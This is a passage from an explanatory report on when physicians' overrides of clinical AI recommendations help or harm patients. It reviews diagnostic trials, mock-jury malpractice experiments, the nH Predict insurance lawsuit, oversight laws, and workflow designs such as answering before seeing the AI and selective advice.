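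Test results can also be written down. The objection is mainly about what a physician learns by being in the room, and none of these studies measured how much that helps. It may help less than physicians think. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the patient's history brought radiologists only slightly closer to the expert panel. What a physician learns in the room may also help a few patients a great deal and the rest not at all, as with the broken leg, and then an average over 76 patients would hardly show it.

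A physician can also tell the model what she sees, for example that the patient is grey and sweating. This removes one of the model's disadvantages without overriding its recommendation. Emanuel and colleagues could accept this and still hold that she should not have the final word. The argument about context is strongest for information that nobody has written down or that a physician can't easily put into words.

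### The replies from the profession and from *Science*

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, published a framework on their role in the same week as the essay. The AMA accepts that individual tasks will change, but lists lasting responsibilities such as keeping patients' trust and exercising clinical judgement. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, insists that physicians must stay in the loop, and asks whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine.

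That question doesn't affect the essay's main claim, which covers only five cognitive tasks. A physician may be essential to a patient in other ways and still make the diagnosis worse by changing it. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This evidence has the same weakness, because it measures what physicians prefer and not how often they catch errors.

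Whyte's objections to the evidence are better. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports his complaints that several of the studies were simulations, some were not blinded, and not all of them support the thesis. He also cited a February 2026 *Nature* paper, which found that most patients could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' knowledge. This is directly relevant to the first of the five tasks, getting information from the patient. Emanuel replied that ChatGPT had existed for less than four years and that his forecast was about the next four. That is reasonable for a forecast, but a hospital deciding today can't use it as evidence.

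TecnoAndroid also reports that Wachter, whose book the essay disputes, agreed with the essay that the human sometimes spoils the result. He expects physicians to remain necessary for other things, such as giving a patient a grave prognosis. The physician Vinay Prasad thinks it "absolutely possible" that a doctor with AI is, or will be, worse than AI alone, and says he is surprised that anyone disagrees.

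Hopkins and Cornelisse wrote in a *Science* commentary, published beside the study by Brodeur and colleagues, that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor", and that showing a model performs at a physician's level on real clinical work is much harder. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials in ordinary care, noting that emergency decisions are often about who needs help first and where a patient should go rather than the exact diagnosis. One of them, Raj Manrai, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* that nobody involved believed the findings supported replacing doctors.

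Better diagnoses may also fail to make patients healthier. According to Hindustan Times, AI improved diagnoses in a 2026 trial in Kenya but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. None of the comparisons between physicians and models described above measured patient outcomes.

### Where the argument fits

Adjusting insulin doses is probably the best example of a task where correcting the model would do harm. In a 2023 randomised trial cited in the *JAMA* paper, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it in the usual way. The program needs little information, mainly blood-sugar readings and the current dose, and the patient's next readings show within days whether the dose was right. A physician who changed each dose would probably add delay and seldom know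 anything that justified the change.

Even this trial compared the program with ordinary care, not with a physician correcting the program. Part of the gain may come from adjusting doses more often rather than choosing them better. Clinicians also keep a role. In UpDoc, a similar product cleared by the American regulator, they set the targets and limits before the program gives any advice, so they have no correct recommendations to overturn.

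The argument also has some force when a physician gives a second opinion from the same written record as the model. She has no contextual knowledge to add, and formulas have outperformed clinicians in such comparisons since Meehl's time. A hospital would still need to measure the model's accuracy on its own patients. Xing notes that the Boston study doesn't report which patients the model fails, and if the errors were concentrated among elderly patients, for example, the argument might not hold for them. Medical Economics reports that the essay itself cites a few recent studies, some of them on cases with atypical features, in which physicians alone matched or beat AI.

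The evidence doesn't yet cover a physician at the bedside of a patient whose condition is changing. She can examine him again or try a treatment and watch what happens, and the written cases include none of this. In sepsis, nobody knows the right treatment for a particular patient, so researchers can't establish that a model is better than the clinician. Long admissions are also untested. Adam Rodman, one of the leaders of the Boston study, doubts that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

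Length of stay is even less like the essay's five tasks. In the São Paulo study, neither the software nor the physicians predicted it well, and even a model that made much better use of the record could lack facts such as when a care home will have a bed.

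## What do the law and employers do to a clinician who overrides?

A physician deciding whether to override a recommendation may also consider what will happen to her if she is wrong. The patient could sue her for ignoring the computer, and her employer may have told her how closely to follow it. These pressures can change how often she overrides without making her better at recognising which recommendations are wrong.

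*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, notes that legal doctrine has traditionally placed liability on clinicians. To win a malpractice suit, a patient generally has to show that the physician owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether she breached her duty by asking what a reasonably careful physician would have done. Most of the evidence on how a model's recommendation affects their decision comes from mock juries.

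### Mock juries and a missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. One case involved bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, who suffered permanent brain damage, and the other involved lung cancer in a patient who died.

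The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story. One left out AI. In the others the radiologist had used an AI system, which had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the system made mistakes. These are the results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no AI | Just over 56% |
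| The radiologist and the AI both missed it | 50% |
| The AI flagged it and the radiologist dismissed the flag | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that, for the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had dismissed the AI's flag, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and the patient suffered the same harm. About 17 fewer jurors in every 100 supported her when she dismissed a correct AI flag, which is a harmful override, than when she made the mistake without AI. When the AI made the same mistake, she lost no support and may have gained a little, though the 6-point difference could be due to chance.

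The experiment suggests that a flag makes the radiologist look more careless, but the percentages are not her chances of losing a lawsuit. Participants gave individual opinions on a written summary, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and have to reach a verdict together. Discussion could widen or narrow the gap.

### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

Jurors have some reason to blame a radiologist more when she had a warning from an AI, but how much more should depend on what share of the system's warnings are false. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 emergency head scans, of which 50 show bleeding. It flags 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so 95 of its 140 flags, or 68%, are false. A juror who knows only that the AI was right this time can't tell that a radiologist using this system has to dismiss most of its flags to do her job well.

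Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient when they knew nothing about the system's errors, according to Brown University. That fell to one-third when they knew its false omission rate, which is the share of scans it labels clear that are not. In the example above, that rate would be 5 in 860, or 0.6%.

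Bernstein argues that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the cases where the radiologist dismissed a flag, but not those where she agreed with the AI. In those cases, jurors may have reasoned that a bleed was probably hard to see if a system that rarely misses bleeds had missed it.

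The remedy works only if someone has measured the error rate and the court lets jurors hear it. A developer's figure may not apply to the hospital that treated the patient, because the share of flags that are false depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had bleeding, the same system would raise 9 true flags and 99 false ones, so 92% of its flags would be false.

### Reading the scan twice

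Bernstein and several of the same colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the blame she receives. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026, describes a 50-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flags bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist sees none. The patient receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and worsens bleeding, and suffers permanent brain damage.

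Of the 282 participants, 142 read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and 106 of them (74.7%) sided with the patient. The other 140 read that she had looked at it twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after, and 74 of them (52.9%) sided with the patient. That 52.9% is close to the 56% for a radiologist who had no AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

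The two groups differed in both the number of readings and their order. The radiologist who read twice had formed an opinion before the AI could influence it, and jurors may have given her credit for that rather than for the second reading. The preprint leaves both possibilities open, and a hospital would want to know which is right because reading once before seeing the AI takes less time than reading twice.

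Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had misread the same scan twice than towards one who had misread it once. The second reading didn't help this patient. It might help others, but that depends on how often radiologists correct themselves on a second look, which a mock-jury study can't measure.

### Why another test is safer for the physician

If an AI wrongly flags a scan and the radiologist dismisses the flag, she spares the patient a needless test, and nobody sues her. If she dismisses a correct flag, the patient may sue, and jurors will probably judge her more harshly than if there had been no AI. Accepting every flag protects her from such a lawsuit, and the patient and the insurer pay for most of the extra tests. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Grayson Baird, one of the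 researchers, thinks radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high."

Let p be the chance, in her judgement, that a flagged finding is real, T the cost to her of ordering another test, and L the cost to her of a lawsuit over a finding she dismissed. If she considered only her own interests, she would order the test whenever

p × L > T

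which is the same as

p > T ÷ L.

Suppose L rises in proportion to the share of jurors who would side with the patient. The AI's flag raises that share from 56% to 73%, so L becomes 1.3 times as large. A radiologist's threshold for ordering another test then falls by 23%, for example from a 2% chance of bleeding to about 1.5%. This is only a rough illustration, since most malpractice cases never reach a jury and physicians care about their patients as well as lawsuits.

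The extra tests would find some real disease. Suppose that without fear of a lawsuit, the radiologist in the example above would dismiss 80 of the 95 false flags and 5 of the 45 true ones. If she accepts all 140 instead, she finds 5 more bleeds but orders 80 more unnecessary follow-ups, or 16 for each bleed. That may be worthwhile for a brain bleed, but it would not be for a finding that rarely harms anyone. Follow-up can also do harm, because a false flag can delay t-PA for a stroke patient who has no bleeding and may need the drug quickly.

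In this example, fear of liability lowers the spoil rate, because she no longer rejects true flags, and the catch rate, because she no longer corrects false ones. It doesn't help her find bleeds the AI fails to flag. If she misses one too, the mock-jury results suggest that she is no worse off in court than if she had worked alone. She therefore has less legal reason to check a scan the AI has called clear than to accept a flag.

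### Overriding advice about treatment

Radiologists judge whether something is there, and a later test can usually settle it, but a physician treating a patient may have to choose between the usual care and a model's advice to depart from it. Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage physicians from following unusual advice, since courts tend to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts.

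Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and her physician accepts or rejects the advice. The treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who took the role of the court's expert.

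The table arranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI advised it | Standard dose, AI advised against it | Non-standard dose, AI advised it | Non-standard dose, AI advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

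(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a 7-point scale.)

Among Americans, the AI's support added 0.42 points to the rating of either dose, and choosing the standard dose added 0.29 points whether or not the AI agreed. So a physician who followed unusual advice was rated about as highly as one who rejected it and gave standard care. German physicians were clearly more critical of a non-standard dose when the AI had advised against it, but the AI's advice made no significant difference to their rating of the standard dose. The German public was more critical of the standard dose when the AI had advised against it, but the advice made no significant difference to their rating of a non-standard dose.

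The lowest rating in every row went to the physician who overrode the AI to depart from standard care. This is a problem for overrides based on contextual knowledge, because a clinician who knows something unusual about a patient will often have an unusual treatment in mind. She could explain her reason in court, but the experiment varied only the AI's advice and the physician's response, so it can't show how much a good reason would help her. The penalty was modest. Even the lowest average was above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to consider all four decisions reasonable.

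The German physicians came from four academic hospitals, and all the responses date from 2023 and 2024. Attitudes to AI may have changed since then, although the American results closely match those that Tobia and colleagues published in 2021.

### Few real cases, and a request for protection

Researchers use invented cases because they have hardly any real ones to study. Penn State Health News points out that most malpractice cases end in settlements that never enter the public record, and that cases that go to court take years. Experts told Bettelheim that radiology has few legal precedents for how AI might change liability.

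One of the few public cases is a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening program for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The case doesn't settle what happens to a physician who overrides a recommendation, but it does suggest why vendors like to promise that a clinician will make the final decision. Such a clause can protect the vendor even if clinicians rarely catch the program's errors.

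The public may take a similar view of liability. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, whom Bettelheim quotes from *JAMA Health Forum*, found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because they see the human operator as in control.

The American Medical Association, whose chief executive had objected to the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI, wants legislators to change this. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which shift the cost of claims from one party to another. In November the association's House of Delegates called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended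 injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the American Medical Association will also press for laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline to follow its recommendation. Such a law would remove the penalty that the mock juries imposed, so radiologists would have much less reason to order tests they think unnecessary.

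The association's policy, if it became law, could also leave some patients with nobody to sue. If a model wrongly labels a scan clear and the physician follows it, the patient could sue the vendor. But if the model correctly flags a bleed and the physician dismisses it, the vendor has done nothing wrong, and the physician would be protected too unless the law made an exception for careless refusals. The association represents physicians, who would benefit from this protection. Its policy is a request to legislators, so the existing rules still apply.

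### Nearly no room to depart from the forecast

Employers can put more direct pressure on staff than a distant risk of being sued. The best-documented example comes from insurance. A program called nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient needs in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit after leaving hospital. Its owner, naviHealth, is a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, which insures many older Americans through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health programme for people over 65.

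*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program had projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to a staff member's patients as a group, she had slightly more freedom. With 40 patients and an average projection of 20 days, she could exceed the 800 projected days by 8, so a single patient who needed 10 more days would put her over the limit unless others left early. No length-of-stay model described so far comes close to this precision. The São Paulo software missed by about four days on average.

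A target like this also hides the program's errors, because the projection looks accurate when staff cut off a stay on the projected day.

The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. According to the complaint, it stopped because the algorithm had determined that his rehabilitation was complete. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. UnitedHealth has said publicly that the algorithm guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

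Press reports often describe nH Predict as having a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials and that about 90% of those appealed were reversed. Of 100,000 denials, about 200 would be appealed and 180 reversed. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be well below 90%. But if it were 90%, appeals would have corrected only 180 of 90,000 wrong denials, or 0.2%.

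Outside the lawsuit, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators examined appeals over stays in skilled nursing homes and found that Medicare Advantage plans had reversed 97% of the appealed denials naviHealth had processed, and about 95% of appealed denials overall. Review by someone else nearly always changed the result in the cases that got one. These figures don't show how much of the fault lay with the program, since naviHealth's reversal rate was barely higher than the average.

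The case has not gone to trial. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims to continue, ruling that federal law did not block the argument that UnitedHealth had broken its promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the program to replace doctors, and what savings it had expected from buying naviHealth. At the end of September 2026 the court had still not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. Because the surviving claims are about who made the coverage decisions, the court could decide the case without establishing how accurate the program was.

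Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. A separate suit against Cigna alleges that its doctors used a system called PxDx to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors who signed the denials can't have considered each patient.

### What the rules ask of the human check

Legislators have responded to such cases mostly by requiring human involvement. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

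These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments have moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already cover.

Even then, Article 14 won't require a hospital to measure its catch rate or spoil rate. A hospital could train its physicians about automation bias, give them a button to reject outputs, and never find out whether they reject the right ones. Training may not be enough, since the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's suggestions contained errors. A model that only helps managers plan beds by forecasting patients' stays may fall outside the high-risk class.

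In American law, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not oversee software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets several conditions, because it then does not count as a device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so a program that looks for brain bleeds on scans remains a device whatever explanation it gives.

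The physician's review therefore replaces the regulator's, but the law requires only that she be able to carry it out, not that she have time to or that she catch more errors when she does. The experiments on explanations give little reason to assume that she will catch more. An explanation that a second program writes afterwards, as in the skin-cancer experiment, may also look like the basis for a recommendation without being one.

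California's SB 1120, which has applied to insurers since January 2025, allows only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue to deny or reduce care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's algorithm must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups. The law doesn't set a minimum time for each review or require insurers to publish how often their reviewers depart from the algorithm. A reviewer who approves every denial after a glance might break the spirit of the law, but the signed forms would look the same as those of a reviewer who had read each record.

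KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that eight other states enacted limits in 2026 on insurers' ability to rely solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. The word "solely" could allow an insurer to comply by having a person sign the decision without reviewing it. California also passed a law in 2026 that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. This rule comes closest to addressing pressure from an employer, and a hospital that set its own staff a target like naviHealth's would find it hard to reconcile the two.

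These state laws might not have helped Gene Lokken, because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage and largely displace state ones. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but can't end coverage on the basis of that prediction alone. An insurer that sets its staff a 1% target can still comply on paper if someone records another reason for ending coverage on the projected day.

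## How can a hospital arrange overrides so that they remove more errors than they add?

Laws on human oversight mostly require that clinicians be able to reject a recommendation, and let the hospital decide how. The hospital can change when clinicians see the recommendation and which cases get a closer look. It can also use their overrides to improve the model, but it needs to find out which were right.

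### Who answers first?

Clinicians who see a model's answer before forming their own tend to anchor on it, as the mammography readers did. A hospital could instead ask them for their own answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared both orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They reused the written cases and scoring from the trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it.

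One explanation for that result was that the physicians did not know how to question a chatbot. Everett and colleagues therefore instructed GPT-4 to follow a fixed procedure. It listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then produce a table that combined its diagnoses with the physician's and showed who had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. The physician could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

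The researchers randomly assigned physicians to one of two groups:

- In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the program and read its analysis before writing their own answers. The table was optional.
- In the physician-first group, 43 physicians answered with their usual reference sources, then pasted in the case and their answers. They saw GPT-4's analysis and the table, and had to keep or revise what they had written.

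The first answers of the physician-first group also served as the measure of how physicians do without AI.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for AI alone, which seems to be the median of 89.5% rounded up.)

Both groups did clearly better with AI than physicians did without it, and neither differed significantly from AI alone. Summaries of the trial can disagree about which order was better, because the result depends on the measure. On the whole score, the AI-first group led by 3 points, which could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group led by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to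 16). That lead is probably less certain than the interval suggests, because the researchers' method treated every case as independent, although each physician completed about four.

The physician-first group shows more clearly what the AI changed, because the researchers could compare each physician's answers before and after the AI's advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The physicians gained 102 points and lost 13, out of a possible 584. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may come from looking at the case again. These counts can't give catch and spoil rates, because the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4's advice was wrong or what physicians did when it was.

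Everett and colleagues credit their procedure for the improvement over the earlier trial. But they did not compare it with an ordinary chatbot, and only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, a smaller share than in the earlier trial.

### An AI that copies the physician

The main reason to ask the physician first is to get two independent opinions, so that a disagreement reveals a possible error. GPT-4's opinion was not independent, because it received the case and the physician's answers in the same message, although the researchers had told it to analyse the case before considering the answers.

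The researchers took 29 cases from each group and checked whether all three of a physician's diagnoses also appeared in GPT-4's analysis. All three appeared in 48% of cases when GPT-4 had received the physician's answers. When it had not, the researchers compared its analysis with another physician's answers to the same case, and all three appeared in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

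Suppose a patient has a clot in the lung, and the physician gives GPT-4 the case along with her own list of pneumonia, bronchitis and heart failure. GPT-4 might have put the clot first if it had worked from the case alone. If it repeats her three diagnoses, the agreement makes her more confident in a wrong answer. A hospital could avoid this by having the program analyse the record before she enters anything, and showing her the result only after she has committed to an answer.

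Even then, the better order depends on how accurate the model is. Seeing the model's answer first probably makes clinicians follow it more often, which lowers both the spoil rate and the catch rate. Suppose clinicians who see it first catch 20% of its errors and spoil 3% of its right answers, while those who give their own answer first catch 40% and spoil 8%.

| Right decisions per 1,000 cases | Model 70% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
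|---|---|---|
| Clinician sees the model's answer first | 739 | 893 |
| Clinician answers first | 764 | 868 |

With these invented rates, the two orders are equally good when the model is 80% accurate. The trial used an AI that scored 87% on six cases. That accuracy favours showing the AI's answer first, so the trial can't show which order is safer with a weaker model. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, answering before seeing the model's answer was better when the model was wrong. Answering first took about a minute longer per case in Everett's trial, although the difference could be due to chance.

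A hospital can also change what happens when a physician does nothing, as the opt-out default for discharge did. If physicians then agree with the model more often, that doesn't mean they catch more errors.

### Sending risky cases to a second reader

A hospital can also use the model to decide which cases get a second clinician, as in the Swedish MASAI trial. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the program marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more.

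Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers from the two years after screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of these cancers in each group.

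| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Called back without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers count as missed here, so sensitivity for the AI group is 338 ÷ (338 + 82). The radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings, called back 83 more women and found 76 more cancers.

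The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the evidence on detection. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The estimated change was a 12% fall, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore rules out a large rise but doesn't show that the rate fell.

The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of its 76 extra cancers were probably not about to cause symptoms and would have appeared later, or perhaps never. Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even ones that would never have made the woman ill. Later screening rounds would help to show how many of the extra cancers would have been found later anyway.

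This arrangement can work because cancers are concentrated among the examinations with the highest scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past screening examinations in Norway, reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and 45.0% of the interval cancers. In MASAI, radiologists did about 15 readings beyond the first for every 100 women, so the second radiologist's time went to a small group that contained most of the cancers.

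If the same proportions held in Sweden, about 13% of the cancers that two radiologists would normally find were each read by only one radiologist, who had seen a score below 10. That radiologist was the only check on the program's mistake, and the low score may have made her less suspicious. MASAI can't show whether this happened, because it measured only the combined effect of the scores, the marks and the second readings.

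*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and examinations with high AI scores went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged them. This prevents anchoring during the first two readings, but it can't save as much time as MASAI did because two radiologists still read every examination.

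Other proposals remove the human reader from some cases. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that AI triage could cut radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The average number of readings per examination would fall from two to 0.6, so at least 40% of examinations would have no human reader to catch the model's errors. As with Agarwal and colleagues' proposal to assign X-rays to either the model or a radiologist, the hospital has to be confident that the model is good enough for the cases it handles alone.

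A cut-off score that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset the cut-off. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, told Lund University that there was "a rather low bar to get started", because a hospital mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems, but a hospital may also have to reset the cut-off.

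A model can also send patients for another test, which may reveal something that neither the radiologist nor the model could see. Alto Adige's *Tumore del seno, Ia scopre le donne ad alto rischio* reports on a trial in which an AI tool re-examined the mammograms of 59,810 women whose results were clear and rated 4,555 of them as high risk. Of these, 1,315 were randomly assigned to an extra MRI scan or ordinary screening. Over 27 months, 5 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had a delayed diagnosis, compared with 26 per 1,000 in the ordinary screening group. Delayed diagnoses included interval cancers, invasive tumours over 15 millimetres and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. If the groups were equal in size, these rates represent about 3 women and 17 women, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports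 that the results appeared in the *Lancet*. Regulators have not yet approved the tool for clinical use.

### Models that don't always give advice

A model can also help by withholding its recommendation when showing it would do more harm than good. Researchers distinguish this from deferral, in which the model decides some cases alone and passes the others to a person. With selective advice, the person decides every case but sees a recommendation in only some.

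Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, developed an algorithm for this called TeamRules. It starts with a record of the person's past decisions, how confident she was in each, and whether she accepted advice that contradicted her. From this it estimates p, the chance that she would accept such advice in a given case. It then searches for simple if-then rules that make the following total as small as possible:

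total loss = sum over all cases of [p × (1 if the decision is wrong) + α × (1 if the advice contradicts her)]

The "decision" is the rule's answer where a rule applies, and the clinician's own answer where none does. α is the loss from working through a disagreement, relative to the loss from a wrong decision. If α is 0, disagreements add no loss. If α is 1, a disagreement is as bad as the error it might correct, so the model should never contradict the clinician.

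Suppose a model would contradict a physician's yes-or-no answers for 30 patients and be right about 25 of them. If she accepts 60% of its advice, she corrects 15 errors and introduces 3, a net gain of 12 correct answers. The advice is worth giving if α is below 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. If she would accept only 10%, the net gain is 2, and α would have to be below 0.07. TeamRules also withholds any recommendation that it predicts she is more likely to reject than accept.

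The researchers tested TeamRules on simulated people who made decisions such as whether to approve a loan. With α set to 0, the share of wrong decisions in the loan data was as follows.

| Simulated person | No advice | Advice in every case | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice only where her own judgement is weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Usually accepts advice where she is weak, but not always | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
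| Accepts advice only where her own judgement is strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Selective advice did slightly worse when the person was good at judging advice, but avoided a large loss when she was bad at it. However, the algorithm had an exact model of how each simulated person would respond. A hospital would have to estimate each clinician's responses from a limited number of disagreements. A clinician might also take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, as the breast-screening readers in Taib's experiment seemed to do with unmarked images.

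### What overrides can teach a model

Clinicians' overrides could also improve the model. Singh and colleagues (April 2026) propose that a hospital use them as training data, much as developers train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. The right response to an override depends on why the clinician made it.

| Reason for the override | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| She knows something the system doesn't | Add that information to the model's inputs |
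| She judges the same information differently | Use the override to change the recommendation |
| She lacks time or staff | Leave the override out of the training data |
| A local protocol takes precedence | Build the protocol into the system |
| She isn't confident about giving the treatment | Give her support, and keep the recommendation |

The hospital has to ask clinicians why they override a recommendation. Singh and colleagues suggest one or two clicks, with choices such as "patient preference" or "not comfortable initiating", because even 10 seconds of typing is too much for a clinician who handles dozens of recommendations an hour. The system should also record what the clinician did instead, since a rejection alone shows only that she disliked the recommendation. In the Connecticut hospitals, physicians' comments about patients who weren't ready to leave served a similar purpose.

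Clinicians may choose whichever reason is quickest to click, so Singh and colleagues propose also inferring the reason for an override from other evidence. For example, if one clinician always rejects a recommendation that most of her skilled colleagues accept, she may lack experience with the treatment.

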